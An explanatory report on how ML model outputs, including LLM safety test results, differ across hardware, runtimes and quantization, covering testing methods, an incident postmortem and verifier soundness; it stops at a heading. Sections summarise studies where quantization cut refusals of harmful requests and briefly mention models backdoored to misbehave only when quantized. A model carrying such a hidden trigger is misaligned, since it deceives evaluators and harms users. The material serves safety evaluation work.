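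Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, recalculated the weights from the original model for each new scale. At each of three model sizes, the two kernels matched on all eight texts with power-of-two scales, compared with none with ordinary scales. The switch to power-of-two scales changed perplexity by −0.28 to +0.48 percent. In the two smaller models, where Chen could also compare individual layers, every layer matched exactly with the new scales.

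Exact agreement also makes some faults easier to detect. When two correct kernels can differ by one step, a test has to allow differences of that size. Chen injected five kinds of fault into the rescaling and rounding code, such as using too little precision for the scales. None moved an output by more than one step, so the test passed all of them when the model used ordinary scales. With power-of-two scales, any difference suggests a fault, and the test caught one of the five kinds, a kernel that cut off digits instead of rounding, whenever it changed an output.

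These results apply to one pair of kernels on one model of GPU, and they don't extend to all the software around them. In Chen's first set of experiments, a different serving program, SGLang, agreed with the original on only one of eight texts, even with power-of-two scales.

Shin tried the same remedy across two devices, the Raspberry Pi and the Intel processor, changing every scale in ResNet-50 to a power of two and recalculating the weights. But agreement fell from 958 images to 919 when Shin rounded each scale to the nearest power of two, and to 869 when Shin rounded up to the next one.

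Shin's explanation is that the new scales made the INT8 steps coarser, so each rounding difference had a larger effect. Consistent with this, the typical difference between the two devices' scores grew by a factor of 2.35 with the nearest powers and 4.34 with the larger ones. Shin also considered whether the new scales had produced more exact halves, which the kernels round differently, but their number barely changed.

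This explanation is incomplete, because coarser steps can only enlarge a difference that already exists. The layers would have matched if both devices had calculated the same sums, multiplied them exactly and followed the same rounding rule, so at least one of those conditions must have failed, or the differences began in another operator. Clipped sums on the Intel processor could be one cause but are unlikely to be the only one. Larger scales make the stored integers smaller, which should make clipping rarer, yet the version with the largest scales had the lowest agreement. Comparing the raw 32-bit sums from the two machines, layer by layer, would show whether they already differ before rescaling.

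## Do a language model's safety test results hold on another platform?

Overall scores often change little when a language model moves to another platform with the same weights, prompts and settings, even though many individual answers differ. The largest shifts in test results have mostly come from quantized weights and from runtimes that alter the prompt or settings without the user's knowledge. The size and direction of these shifts vary so much between models that nobody can yet predict them.

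### One changed token

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, the runtime picks one, and that token becomes part of the input for the next step. With greedy decoding, the runtime always picks the highest-scoring token, so there is no deliberate randomness. But if rounding changes which token scores highest at step 40, the model has different input text at every later step.

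*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which two runs of the same model continued an answer with different words. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the other, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. The first two probabilities have a ratio of 1.133, or e^0.125, so the underlying scores were 0.125 apart. That is the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers from 16 to 32, so a single rounding step may have caused the difference between the runs.

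Rounding differences are more likely to change a long text than a short one. If each token has a probability p of changing, a text of n tokens stays the same with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, this probability is 82 percent for 200 tokens and 0.7 percent for 5,000. Real changes are not spread this evenly, but the calculation helps explain why models that write out long chains of reasoning are the least stable.

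Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding in 12 settings, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). One reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, gave answers that diverged somewhere across the 12 settings on more than 90 percent of a set of maths problems in bfloat16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. Its accuracy on those problems varied much less, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The study's headline figure of 9 percent variation in accuracy comes from AIME'24, which has only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

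FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with bfloat16. Yuan and colleagues also tried storing the weights in 16 bits and doing all the calculations in FP32. This used 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of answers diverged.

A model's output can change with batch size because a kernel can give the same result every time for one batch size but add numbers in a different order for another. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the reply to a prompt on a busy server can therefore depend on which other requests arrive at the same moment. Some kernels avoid this by using the same order for every batch size. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), these kernels slow matrix multiplication by about 20 percent, and their results still differ between types of GPU.

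### The same drone model on a Mac and a circuit board

UAVBench is a set of multiple-choice questions about decisions a drone might face. In one, a drone is searching near an airport in a strengthening crosswind with a 30 percent battery reserve. The options include climbing to 180 metres, which would break a 150-metre limit, and descending to 60 metres, which is correct.

*Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (Michelson, Muric and colleagues, 2026) tested two small language models on 2,000 of these questions. Each model ran on an Apple Mac and on a Qualcomm RB3, a development board for robots, with the same 4-bit file, prompts and generation settings. The Mac used Metal to run the models, and the RB3 used OpenCL.

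| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | LFM2 2.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the Mac | 41.10% | 69.30% |
| Correct on the RB3 | 41.05% | 68.30% |
| Answers that changed, out of 1,999 | 56 | 224 |
| Right only on the Mac | 13 | 79 |
| Right only on the RB3 | 12 | 59 |
| Wrong on both, in different ways | 31 | 86 |

(One question was too long to run and counted as wrong on both machines.)

LFM2 changed about one answer in nine, but its score fell by only one point because most of the gains and losses cancelled out. Neither model's drop in accuracy was statistically significant. The models answered with a single letter, so these changes occurred without differences building up over a long text.

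Michelson and colleagues then checked whether the changes were random. For each model, they chose 20 questions on which the machines had disagreed and 20 on which they had agreed, and ran each question three more times on both machines. Every disagreement reappeared each time, and each machine's scores for the seven answer letters did not change between repetitions.

The researchers also fed both machines identical token IDs, the numbers that represent a prompt's tokens. The machines still gave different answers, so differences in prompt preparation cannot be the cause. The researchers did not trace the disagreements to a particular kernel, and the two machines used different builds of the runtime. The experiment therefore compares two complete platforms and does not isolate the effect of the chip.

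Repeating a test on one platform reveals random variation, which averaging more runs reduces, but it does not reveal a stable difference between platforms. A developer who ran the drone questions ten times on the Mac would probably get the same answers each time and still not know how the model would answer on the RB3. Error bars from repeated runs describe only the platform that produced them.

A third model, H2O Lightning 4B, returns a probability for each option. It gave the same answer on the Mac and the RB3 for 97 of 100 questions, but on 32 questions at least one probability differed by more than 0.01. The largest difference was 0.17. If a drone acted only when a probability exceeded 0.5, a difference of that size could change whether it acted.

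### Runtimes that change the prompt or the settings

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared five runtimes with a reference, Hugging Face's Transformers library. They tested five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters with greedy decoding, 16-bit weights, one type of GPU and one request at a time. They repeated each test with 12 random seeds.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.47 percent on a maths test in Transformers and 61.87 percent in Ollama, a popular program built on llama.cpp. Neither score varied between seeds. Pape and colleagues traced much of the gap to two hidden defaults in Ollama. Ollama added a start-of-text marker to the prompt and applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Removing the marker raised accuracy by 7.35 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.67.

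The remaining numerical differences were less consistent. For example, when two tokens had equal scores, Transformers always chose the one with the lower ID, while a runtime called LMDeploy chose arbitrarily. Making LMDeploy follow the same rule lowered one model's score on a science test by 3.54 points (seven of 198 questions), but changed little or nothing in other cases.

Pape and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, varied by 8.9 points between runtimes. They studied causes only on the maths and science tests, so how much of this variation came from rounding is unknown. The hidden defaults are an obvious possible cause, because they had some of their largest effects on this model.

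In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) compared five ways to run three models of about a billion parameters, and their tests included two of social bias. With greedy decoding, bias scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.037 for Llama 3.2 1B, but by only 0.007 for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.004 for Gemma 3 1B. One of the largest shifts for Llama came from LangChain, software that handled the prompt differently but used the same weights and kernels as the reference.

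Masoudian and colleagues attribute another result to kernels, but a difference in repetition penalty may explain it better. Results in vLLM almost exactly matched the reference for Llama and Gemma but differed on 10 of 11 measures for Qwen. Qwen is the only one of the three whose default repetition penalty differs between the two programs (1.1 in the reference and 1.0 in vLLM), and the listed settings for the greedy tests do not include the penalty. If the researchers left it at its default, the two programs chose Qwen's tokens by different rules.

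### Refusals after quantization

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of six models and various number formats. In nine of them, text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. The worst case was Llama 3.2 1B quantized with GPTQ, a method that uses sample data to choose the 4-bit values. Its refusal rate fell by 68 points, although a standard measure of text quality rose by 8.

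Most of these failures involved GPTQ or AWQ, a similar method. Four formats used by llama.cpp, from the 4-bit Q4_K_M to the 8-bit Q8_0, never changed the refusal rate by more than 2.73 points. A language model labelled the replies, and a second model agreed with it on 89.9 percent of a sample of 11,470, but no humans checked the labels.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found changes in both directions. In one test, Kaya gave three models 562 harmful requests and supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, to see whether the model would continue it. Another test used 400 jailbreak prompts and let the model start its own reply. The table shows how many percentage points more often the 4-bit models complied than the 16-bit originals:

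| Test | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant start supplied | 0.0 | +6.2 | −1.6 |
| Jailbreak prompts | −10.3 | −2.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and −10.3 changes are statistically significant. A language model produced these labels too. Kaya's own labels for Qwen2.5-3B gave a larger but much less certain increase of 19.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 6.0 to 33.4.

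Llama's refusal rate was also 5.7 points higher on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so its lower compliance does not mean that it had become better at recognising harm.

None of the 8-bit versions that Kaya made with the same tool significantly changed a compliance rate, but in the test with a supplied start, they changed the label on 3 to 10 percent of individual prompts. A few changed replies are therefore not evidence that quantization has made a model less safe.

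Both studies found that Q4_K_M changed refusals little, but their results for GPTQ on Llama 3.2 3B conflict. Kadadekar found that GPTQ cut the model's refusals by 21 points, while Kaya found that it cut compliance with jailbreaks by 5.2 points. The studies used different prompts and probably different quantized files. The quantization method and number of bits are evidently not enough to predict a model's behaviour.

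### Changed weights or changed arithmetic?

A quantized model has different weights from the original and runs on different kernels. To separate the two effects, Kaya converted the rounded 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit format and ran them with ordinary 16-bit kernels. The shifts were almost the same as before, at +4.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −10.7 for Llama-3.2-3B, so the changed weights are enough to explain them.

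The pattern of the rounding errors mattered as well as their size. Kaya made six other versions of each model with random errors of the same size, and their average effect was close to zero. Applying only half of the real rounding error to Llama still reduced compliance by 5.8 points but barely changed a standard measure of how well the model predicts text.

To test the arithmetic separately, Kaya ran the original 16-bit weights in both llama.cpp and MLX, Apple's framework for running models on its own chips. The rates differed by 2.5 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.8 for Llama-3.2-3B, and neither difference was significant. The result is encouraging but covers only two models and two runtimes.

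This and the drone results suggest that small differences in arithmetic mostly change close decisions, in both directions, while changed weights can shift many decisions the same way. Coarser arithmetic can also cause such a one-way shift. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports tests of six models on 320 harmful prompts, with only the cache quantized. The cache stores intermediate results from earlier tokens so that the runtime doesn't have to recalculate them.

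With an 8-bit cache, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 1.8 points. With a 2-bit cache, Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate fell from 72.8 to 13.4 percent. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B's rate fell only from 35.6 to 33.4 percent, but the percentages imply that the model complied with about 23 of the 114 prompts it had previously refused and refused about 16 it had previously complied with.

Someone can also create such differences on purpose. Kaya cites research on models that behave well at full precision but badly once quantized, and Pape and colleagues cite attacks that use numerical differences between platforms to activate hidden behaviour. A safety test of the original model on a server could miss both.

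### What a safety evaluation has to record

A safety result applies directly to a deployment only if the tested platform matches the target in every respect that could change the replies. These details need to be in the evaluation report:

| What to record | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact model file and the tool that quantized it | Llama 3.2 3B refused less after GPTQ in one study and complied less in another |
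| The runtime, its version and its backend | LFM2 changed 224 answers between a Mac and an RB3 |
| The precision of the weights, arithmetic and cache | A 2-bit cache cut Gemma 2 9B's refusals by 59 points |
| The chat template and the final token IDs | Removing an added marker raised one model's maths score by 7.35 points |
| All decoding settings, including defaults | Turning off a repetition penalty raised the same model's score by 11.67 points |
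| The chip, driver, number of GPUs and batch size | Over 90 percent of one model's maths answers diverged across 12 settings |

The chat template is the text and markers that software puts around a user's message. Token IDs captured as they enter the model are a better record than the template's name because they include anything the runtime has added. The report should also give the maximum reply length and identify who or what labelled the replies. Kaya stopped replies after 128 tokens, and the human and automatic labels disagreed more than twice as often on replies cut off by this limit as on the others.

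Researchers often leave out even the runtime's name. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 conference papers whose researchers ran language models themselves but published no code. Only 36 percent of these papers named the runtime. When a model runs on someone else's server, outsiders cannot see most details of this kind. Because the provider may change the system at any time, Pape and colleagues recommend recording the provider, model identifier, date and settings, and repeating important tests.

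If the tested platform differs from the target, the developer should run the same prompts on both and compare the replies in pairs. Suppose that b of n prompts get a harmful reply only on the target and c get one only on the original platform. The harmful rate has then changed by (b − c)/n. When b and c are similar, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(b + c) / n

If 10 percent of labels change, the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points with 200 prompts and about 2 with 1,000. A test with 200 prompts could therefore easily miss a three-point rise in harmful replies. The comparison should use the deployed app's own decoding settings, since most of these experiments used greedy decoding and many apps do not. Someone also needs to read the replies that changed, because the refusal rate could stay stable even if the deployed model now answers one very dangerous request.

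## How are platform-dependent faults found, before and after release?

Before release, developers find platform-dependent faults mainly by running the same model on several platforms and comparing the results. This works well for large errors and for operators that fail every time, but it can miss faults that appear only with an unusual input or on a phone that nobody tested. Developers therefore have to keep checking after release, when they may first learn of a fault from a customer's complaint.

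### Comparing two platforms step by step

Differential testing usually has four steps:

1. Choose models and inputs. Real models and recorded inputs are closest to what users will experience, while artificial ones reach combinations of operators that few real models contain.
2. Run each model on every platform with the same weights, inputs and precision, and confirm that it ran on the intended chip.
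3. Compare the outputs number by number, allowing for rounding.
4. If they differ too much, find the first operator whose results diverge.

A common test for the third step is

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol × |b|

where a is a number from the platform under test and b is the same number from the reference platform. The absolute tolerance, atol, matters most for numbers near zero, and the relative tolerance, rtol, for large ones. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, set atol to 0.0005 and rtol to 0.0001.

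Suppose the reference gives 2.0000 and the other platform gives 2.0006. The difference is 0.0006 and the limit is 0.0005 + 0.0001 × 2 = 0.0007, so the number passes. If the reference gives 0.5000 and the other platform gives 0.5006, the difference is the same but the limit is only 0.00055, so the number fails. Every number in the output has to pass, so one failing score out of a classifier's 1,000 counts as a discrepancy.

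Invalid results need a separate rule. A computer returns NaN ("not a number") for calculations such as zero divided by zero, and any comparison with NaN is false. Two platforms that both correctly return NaN would therefore fail the test.

Ordinary rounding differences also tend to grow as they pass through a network, so testers look for a sudden jump in the difference to find the operator responsible. If the average difference is 0.0000002 after the first operator, 0.0000003 after the second, 0.04 after the third and 0.05 after the fourth, testers suspect the third. Wen and colleagues automated this search and grouped the discrepancies by the operator with the sharpest jump, so that engineers can examine one operator instead of hundreds of failing models.

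Huang and colleagues search in a similar way when they add language models to phone engines. They write tests for each layer of the engine, from the code that splits text into tokens down to the kernels, and look for the earliest layer that fails. Before they test a new model, they run the whole procedure on a model the engine already supports. If that model fails, the problem is probably in the test procedure.

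### How wide should the tolerance be?

A tolerance that is too loose misses real faults, while one that is too tight flags harmless rounding, as probably happened when Jajal and colleagues counted any difference of 0.0000001 as a mismatch.

The right tolerance depends partly on the number format. Wen and colleagues' limits are reasonable for FP32, in which neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.0000001 apart. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so two results in that range would fail the test unless they were identical.

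Rounding error also depends on the operator, since a convolution that adds thousands of products accumulates more of it than a single addition. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to verify neural network calculations, combines two kinds of limit for each operator. Floating-point theory gives a worst-case bound that is valid on any hardware that follows the standard. Measurements on real devices give a tighter limit for a particular model. The researchers sampled 50 inputs for each model and recorded the size of the errors at percentiles from the 1st to the 100th. At each percentile, they kept the largest value seen on any input or device.

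Checking several percentiles can expose a kernel that makes every number slightly less accurate without causing any large errors. But because the method keeps the largest errors, a faulty device among those measured would widen the tolerance for all the others.

Scores that differ by less than the tolerance can still reverse a near tie, so testers should count changed answers as well.

### 100,000 models on five accelerators

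Wen and colleagues ran the largest such comparison described here. They collected about 170,000 PyTorch models from public sites, kept 3,711 with distinct architectures, and added 300 from research code. They cut random pieces from these models' graphs and joined them into 100,000 new models of about 1,000 operators each, sometimes replacing an operator with a similar one. Running all the new models on the same random inputs took between 277 and 412 hours, depending on the platform.

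Of the 100,000 models, 87,840 ran on all five platforms. The agreement figures below cover only these models.

| Platform | Operators with hardware acceleration | Outputs that agreed with NVIDIA's | Failures with PyTorch's newer compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 488 | – | under 0.1% |
| AMD MI300X | 488 | 99.8% | under 0.1% |
| Intel Max 1100 | 449 | 99.6% | 0.1% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 407 | 95% | 1.9% |
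| Mac M4 Pro | 332 | 86% | 2.2% |

Wen and colleagues found 13 faulty operators on the Huawei platform and 11 on the Mac. On the Mac, the padding operator corrupted an array's existing values if the padding was too large, for example more than 65,536 numbers for a one-dimensional array. Most of the faulty Huawei operators are needed only for training, so they would not affect a deployed model.

The platforms also handled invalid numbers (NaN) differently. Normally NaN spreads through a calculation to the final result, where developers can see that something went wrong. On the Mac, even an operator that should only rearrange numbers sometimes turned NaN into zero, which removed this sign of the error.

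Some discrepancies came from differences in the timing of parallel calculations. One operator, when its list of positions contained repeats, gave the same result in all 10,000 runs on NVIDIA's chip but three different results on AMD's. Other discrepancies came from calculations with no defined answer. Dividing a positive integer by zero gave 4,294,967,295 on NVIDIA's chip, 0 on the Mac, and the original number plus one on AMD's chip. In such a case, the fault is the division by zero in the model.

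AMD's 99.8 percent makes its chip look better than it is, because the comparison of outputs left out models that had failed on NVIDIA's chip. About 1,700 fewer models stopped with an error for reading outside a table on AMD's chip than on NVIDIA's. Many of those that kept running on AMD's chip produced outputs that might look correct to a person.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when two platforms share software. AMD and NVIDIA use the same code generator, which failed on three models on both platforms because it gave two parameters the same name. If the shared code had calculated a wrong number instead, both platforms would probably have produced the same wrong number.

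The researchers next compiled 77,291 models whose outputs had agreed on all platforms. On every platform, PyTorch's older compiler failed on fewer than 0.1 percent of them. The newer one, TorchDynamo, failed on about 2 percent on the Mac and Huawei platforms, mostly because of unsupported operators. On those two platforms, about 1.1 percent of compiled models gave different outputs from the uncompiled versions, and many of the differences were large. In most of the few differences on NVIDIA's and AMD's chips, one version returned NaN where the other returned infinity.

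These percentages do not measure how often real apps fail, because the tests ran random combinations of operators on random numbers, and one faulty operator can cause failures in thousands of these artificial models. The method may also have exaggerated the Mac's problems, because the program often joined mismatched pieces of graph with a padding operator, which is one of the operators that can fail on the Mac.

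Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives 40 platform-specific issues, but the counts for each vendor (1 for NVIDIA, 4 for AMD, 3 for Intel, 11 for the Mac and 13 for Huawei) add up to 32, or 39 with the seven faults found in PyTorch itself. The paper also reports that the Mac disagreed on 14.1 percent of the 87,840 models. That leaves at most about 75,500 models on which all platforms could have agreed, fewer than the 77,291 that went on to the compiler test. These errors are too small to change the ranking of the platforms, but they make the exact figures less reliable.

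### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing checks a set of tests by introducing small faults, called mutations, and seeing whether the tests catch them. Louloudakis built MutateNN to do this for compiled models, and tried 21 mutations on seven image classifiers across four GPUs.

Many of the mutations had the same effect on every GPU. But changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" in the conditions inside kernels made two devices disagree on up to 90.3 percent of labels. After this change, AlexNet, an older classifier, kept nearly all its original labels on a server GPU but only 77.5 percent on a small development board. A developer who allowed a one percent loss of accuracy and tested only on the server would probably have released the faulty model.

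Comparing devices with each other can also miss a fault. When Louloudakis converted the kernels' numbers from FP32 to 16-bit integers, one classifier labelled both a goldfish and an owl "paddle wheel" on every device. To notice this fault, testers would need to compare the outputs with the original model's or with the correct labels.

Researchers also look for bugs in the frameworks themselves through mutation, which alters models or inputs to create new test cases. *Mutation-Based Deep Learning Framework Testing Method in JavaScript Environment* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to TensorFlow.js. To save memory, TensorFlow.js reuses data it has already loaded if new data seem identical, but it can treat two different tables as identical when they have the same dimensions. Tests with inputs of one fixed shape rarely trigger this bug, so Zou and colleagues varied the shapes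 and number formats.

They found 21 distinct crashes, 12 of which developers have confirmed, and 126 cases of invalid or inconsistent results. Rounding and randomness were among the main causes of the 126, so some are presumably harmless.

Many of the bugs that such tools find have little practical importance. Mu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation*, found that existing tools create many invalid models, which crash through no fault of the framework. Developers ignored most of the reported defects, often because they seemed remote from real use. The tools also found many duplicate crashes but few inconsistent outputs, the failures most relevant to silent faults. Mu and colleagues themselves found 39 defects, of which developers confirmed 31 and fixed eight. They recommend that testing tools change models in the ways real developers do.

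### What a clean test proves

A model's answers can change while its accuracy stays similar, as happened in Shin's INT8 tests, so testers need to save each answer and compare the platforms input by input.

If they find no disagreements at all, the true rate could still be above zero. Suppose that two platforms disagree on a proportion p of inputs. The chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the upper limit at 95 percent confidence:

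p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a test of 1,000 inputs finds no disagreements, the upper limit on the true disagreement rate is about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a test of this size would find no disagreements only about one time in 20. A limit of 0.3 percent is good enough for many apps, but a camera system that classifies 30 images a second could still have a disagreement every 11 seconds on average.

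The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent and come from the conditions in which people will use the model. A thousand consecutive frames of video are nearly identical, so they count as far fewer than 1,000 tests, and a limit calculated from daylight photographs doesn't apply at night. After fixing a disagreement, a developer needs to test on new inputs, because finding no disagreements on the old ones doesn't support the 0.3 percent limit.

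The conclusion weakens further when it must cover many devices at once. If 20 phone models each pass 1,000 inputs without a disagreement, the disagreement rate is below about 0.6 percent on all 20, with 95 percent confidence. This calculation gives no limit for untested phone models.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed faults on its servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail three overlapping faults that reached users despite testing. They made some answers from Anthropic's Claude language models worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all of them.

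One fault sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer prompts. Differences between chips did not cause it. At first it affected 0.8 percent of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised this to 16 percent in the worst hour.

A configuration error on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

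The hardest fault to diagnose came from the TPU compiler. Claude's code calculated next-token probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler ran some of these operations in FP32 for speed. Different steps could then give different results for which token was most probable, and the top token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates. Anthropic had noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.

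In August 2025 Anthropic corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second fault. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The method worked correctly on CPUs, but on TPUs the fault came and went depending on which operations ran before or after the method and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

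Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first. It gives several reasons why these measures failed:

- The evaluations were noisy and did not capture the problems users had noticed, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.
- The symptoms and their frequency varied between platforms, so the reports looked like random variation and did not point to one cause.
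- Engineers had no clear way to link complaints to recent changes. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, they did not immediately suspect that day's traffic change.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users had not submitted as feedback, so it was harder to find examples and reproduce the faults.

Anthropic reversed the two TPU changes and switched to an exact method for choosing tokens. It also added tests for unexpected characters, developed more sensitive evaluations, and said it would run evaluations continuously on the servers that handle real requests.

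### Checking phones and computers in use

The same weaknesses in testing could affect a phone app, where faults are harder to control. Anthropic could reverse a change on its own servers, but an app's developer may have to wait for users to install an update. Phones also have far more combinations of chip and software, and the developer does not choose when the operating system changes. However, a phone usually handles one request at a time, so it is less exposed to faults that depend on batch size.

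The developer of VoiceAssist, an audio app from NoiseWorks, learned of a fault on client computers from a customer and described it in a post on Apple's developer forum, *MPS SDPA Attention Kernel Regression on A14-class (M1) in macOS 26.3.1*. The app's model had worked on all Macs with Apple's own chips. After an update to macOS 26, it crashed or produced garbage on the M1 Mac mini, while the same app and model still worked on Macs with an M2 or newer chip.

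The model gave correct results when run only on the CPU, which suggests that the fault was in the GPU software. The developer reported that a contact at Apple suspected the M1 version of a kernel for attention, an operator that relates different parts of the input to each other. According to a short note in the thread, macOS 26.4 fixed the fault. The case is well described, but the thread contains no signed explanation from Apple.

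Releasing the app to a few users first would not have prevented this failure, because the app had not changed. Staged release is more useful for faults in the app's own updates, if the first group includes the affected devices. If 0.5 percent of users have a particular phone model, a random group of 100 users has a 61 percent chance of including none of them. Developers should therefore choose the first group by device as well as size.

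A check at start-up could catch faults introduced by the operating system. The app would include a few reference inputs with their expected outputs, run them on the user's device, and repeat the check whenever the app, runtime, driver or operating system changed. This check would probably have detected the garbage output on the M1 straight away. It is much less likely to catch rare errors. If a fault affects 1 percent of inputs, 20 random reference inputs have only an 18 percent chance of revealing it. Developers can improve the odds by choosing inputs that use every operator and cover a range of sizes.

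If the check fails, the app can switch to a backend that is known to work, usually the CPU. The VoiceAssist developer rejected this as a permanent solution because it was too slow, so an app that must respond quickly may need a smaller model or have to turn the feature off. The fallback needs its own tests, since an INT8 model can give different labels on a device's CPU and GPU. Developers should also record why they added the fallback, because removing an old workaround can expose a fault that nobody knew about, as happened at Anthropic.

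To see a pattern across many devices, developers need telemetry, which is data the app sends back about how it is running. The most useful items are the chip, the software versions, the backend and the result of the start-up check. These reveal much less about a user than a photograph or conversation, although an unusual combination of hardware and software can help identify someone. Because the reference inputs contain nothing personal, the app can also send back the full outputs for them. Engineers investigating a wrong answer to a user's own input may need the input itself, which is more intrusive, so the app should ask the user's permission first.

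Telemetry should also identify which model a device is running. In *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly between iPhone 16 and iPhone 17 Pro Max*, a developer investigated why Apple's built-in language model behaved differently on two phones with the same operating system version. The likely main reason was that the phones had different models, one with a context limit of about 4,000 tokens and the other with a limit of about 8,000.

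## Does a proof about a network hold for the network as deployed?

A test covers only the inputs that somebody tried, while a neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a stated region. But most of these proofs are about the exact mathematical network, and a phone or vehicle computes a rounded version of it. The device can therefore violate a property that was correctly proved for the exact network.

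### What a verifier proves

The property is often robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change its label. For a photograph labelled "tabby cat", the region might contain every picture in which no pixel's brightness differs from the original by more than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The verifier tries to prove that the network labels all these pictures "tabby cat".

Other properties come from engineers' knowledge of the task. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions, which must never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

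A verifier returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. An incomplete verifier leaves some good networks unproved, but an unsound one can approve a dangerous network.

Interval bound propagation is one of the simplest sound methods. It replaces each number in the network with an interval that contains all its possible values, then carries these intervals through the layers. Suppose input a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, input b lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the "cat" score exceeds the "dog" score by 2a − b. The smallest possible lead is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the largest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Since even the smallest lead is above zero, the "cat" score is higher for every input in these ranges.

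The verifier's own arithmetic also needs rounding, so to stay sound it rounds the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up. Interval arithmetic can make intervals much too wide because it doesn't track how numbers are related. For example, if a lies in an interval of width 0.2, it gives a − a the interval [−0.2, 0.2], although a − a is always 0. More advanced verifiers reduce this problem by carrying formulas as well as numbers through the network.

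### A correct bound that misses the device's answer

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can be sound for the network computed in exact arithmetic but unsound for the deployed one, because devices add numbers in different orders and round after each step.

Suppose a network has to add 2²⁴, −2²⁴ and 1 in FP32. A verifier that computes (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gets the interval [1, 1], which is the exact answer because neither step needs rounding. But a device that computes (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ rounds the first sum to 2²⁴ and returns 0, which is outside the proved bound. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, since it would also give 1.

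Szász and colleagues therefore define a separate problem, deployed verification. Let f(x) be the lead of the correct label over each other label. The usual problem is to prove that

f(x) ≥ 0 for every input x in the region.

The deployed problem is to prove that

z ≥ 0 for every input x in the region that the device can represent, and for every output z that the device could produce from x.

If the order of addition varies between runs, one input can have several possible outputs, and the proof has to cover them all.

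Their main results concern simple sums, which every neural network contains:

- Intervals calculated in the device's own order, number format and rounding mode always contain its result. In the example above, following the device's order gives [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 2] after the first step and [0, 2] after the second, which contains both 0 and 1.
- If the device may use any order, a verifier that picks one order can miss a possible result. For example, (1 + 1) + 2²⁴ is exactly 2²⁴ + 2, but a device that computes (2²⁴ + 1) + 1 gets 2²⁴.
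- Sorting the numbers does not reliably find the lowest result. Adding 2²⁴ and three copies of 1.25 from largest to smallest gives 2²⁴ + 6, while adding them from smallest to largest gives 2²⁴ + 4.

The second result also applies to the more advanced methods that Szász and colleagues examined, including one that widens its intervals to allow for rounding. They suspect, but have not proved, that finding the order that gives the lowest or highest result is computationally intractable in general.

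The assumption that a device may use any order allows for more variation than most real devices show. The CPUs that Schlögl and colleagues tested always repeated their own results, and even the GPUs switched between only a limited number of methods. The mathematics therefore shows that these verifiers offer no general guarantee for deployed networks, but not that their proofs are often wrong in practice.

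### Testing real verifiers

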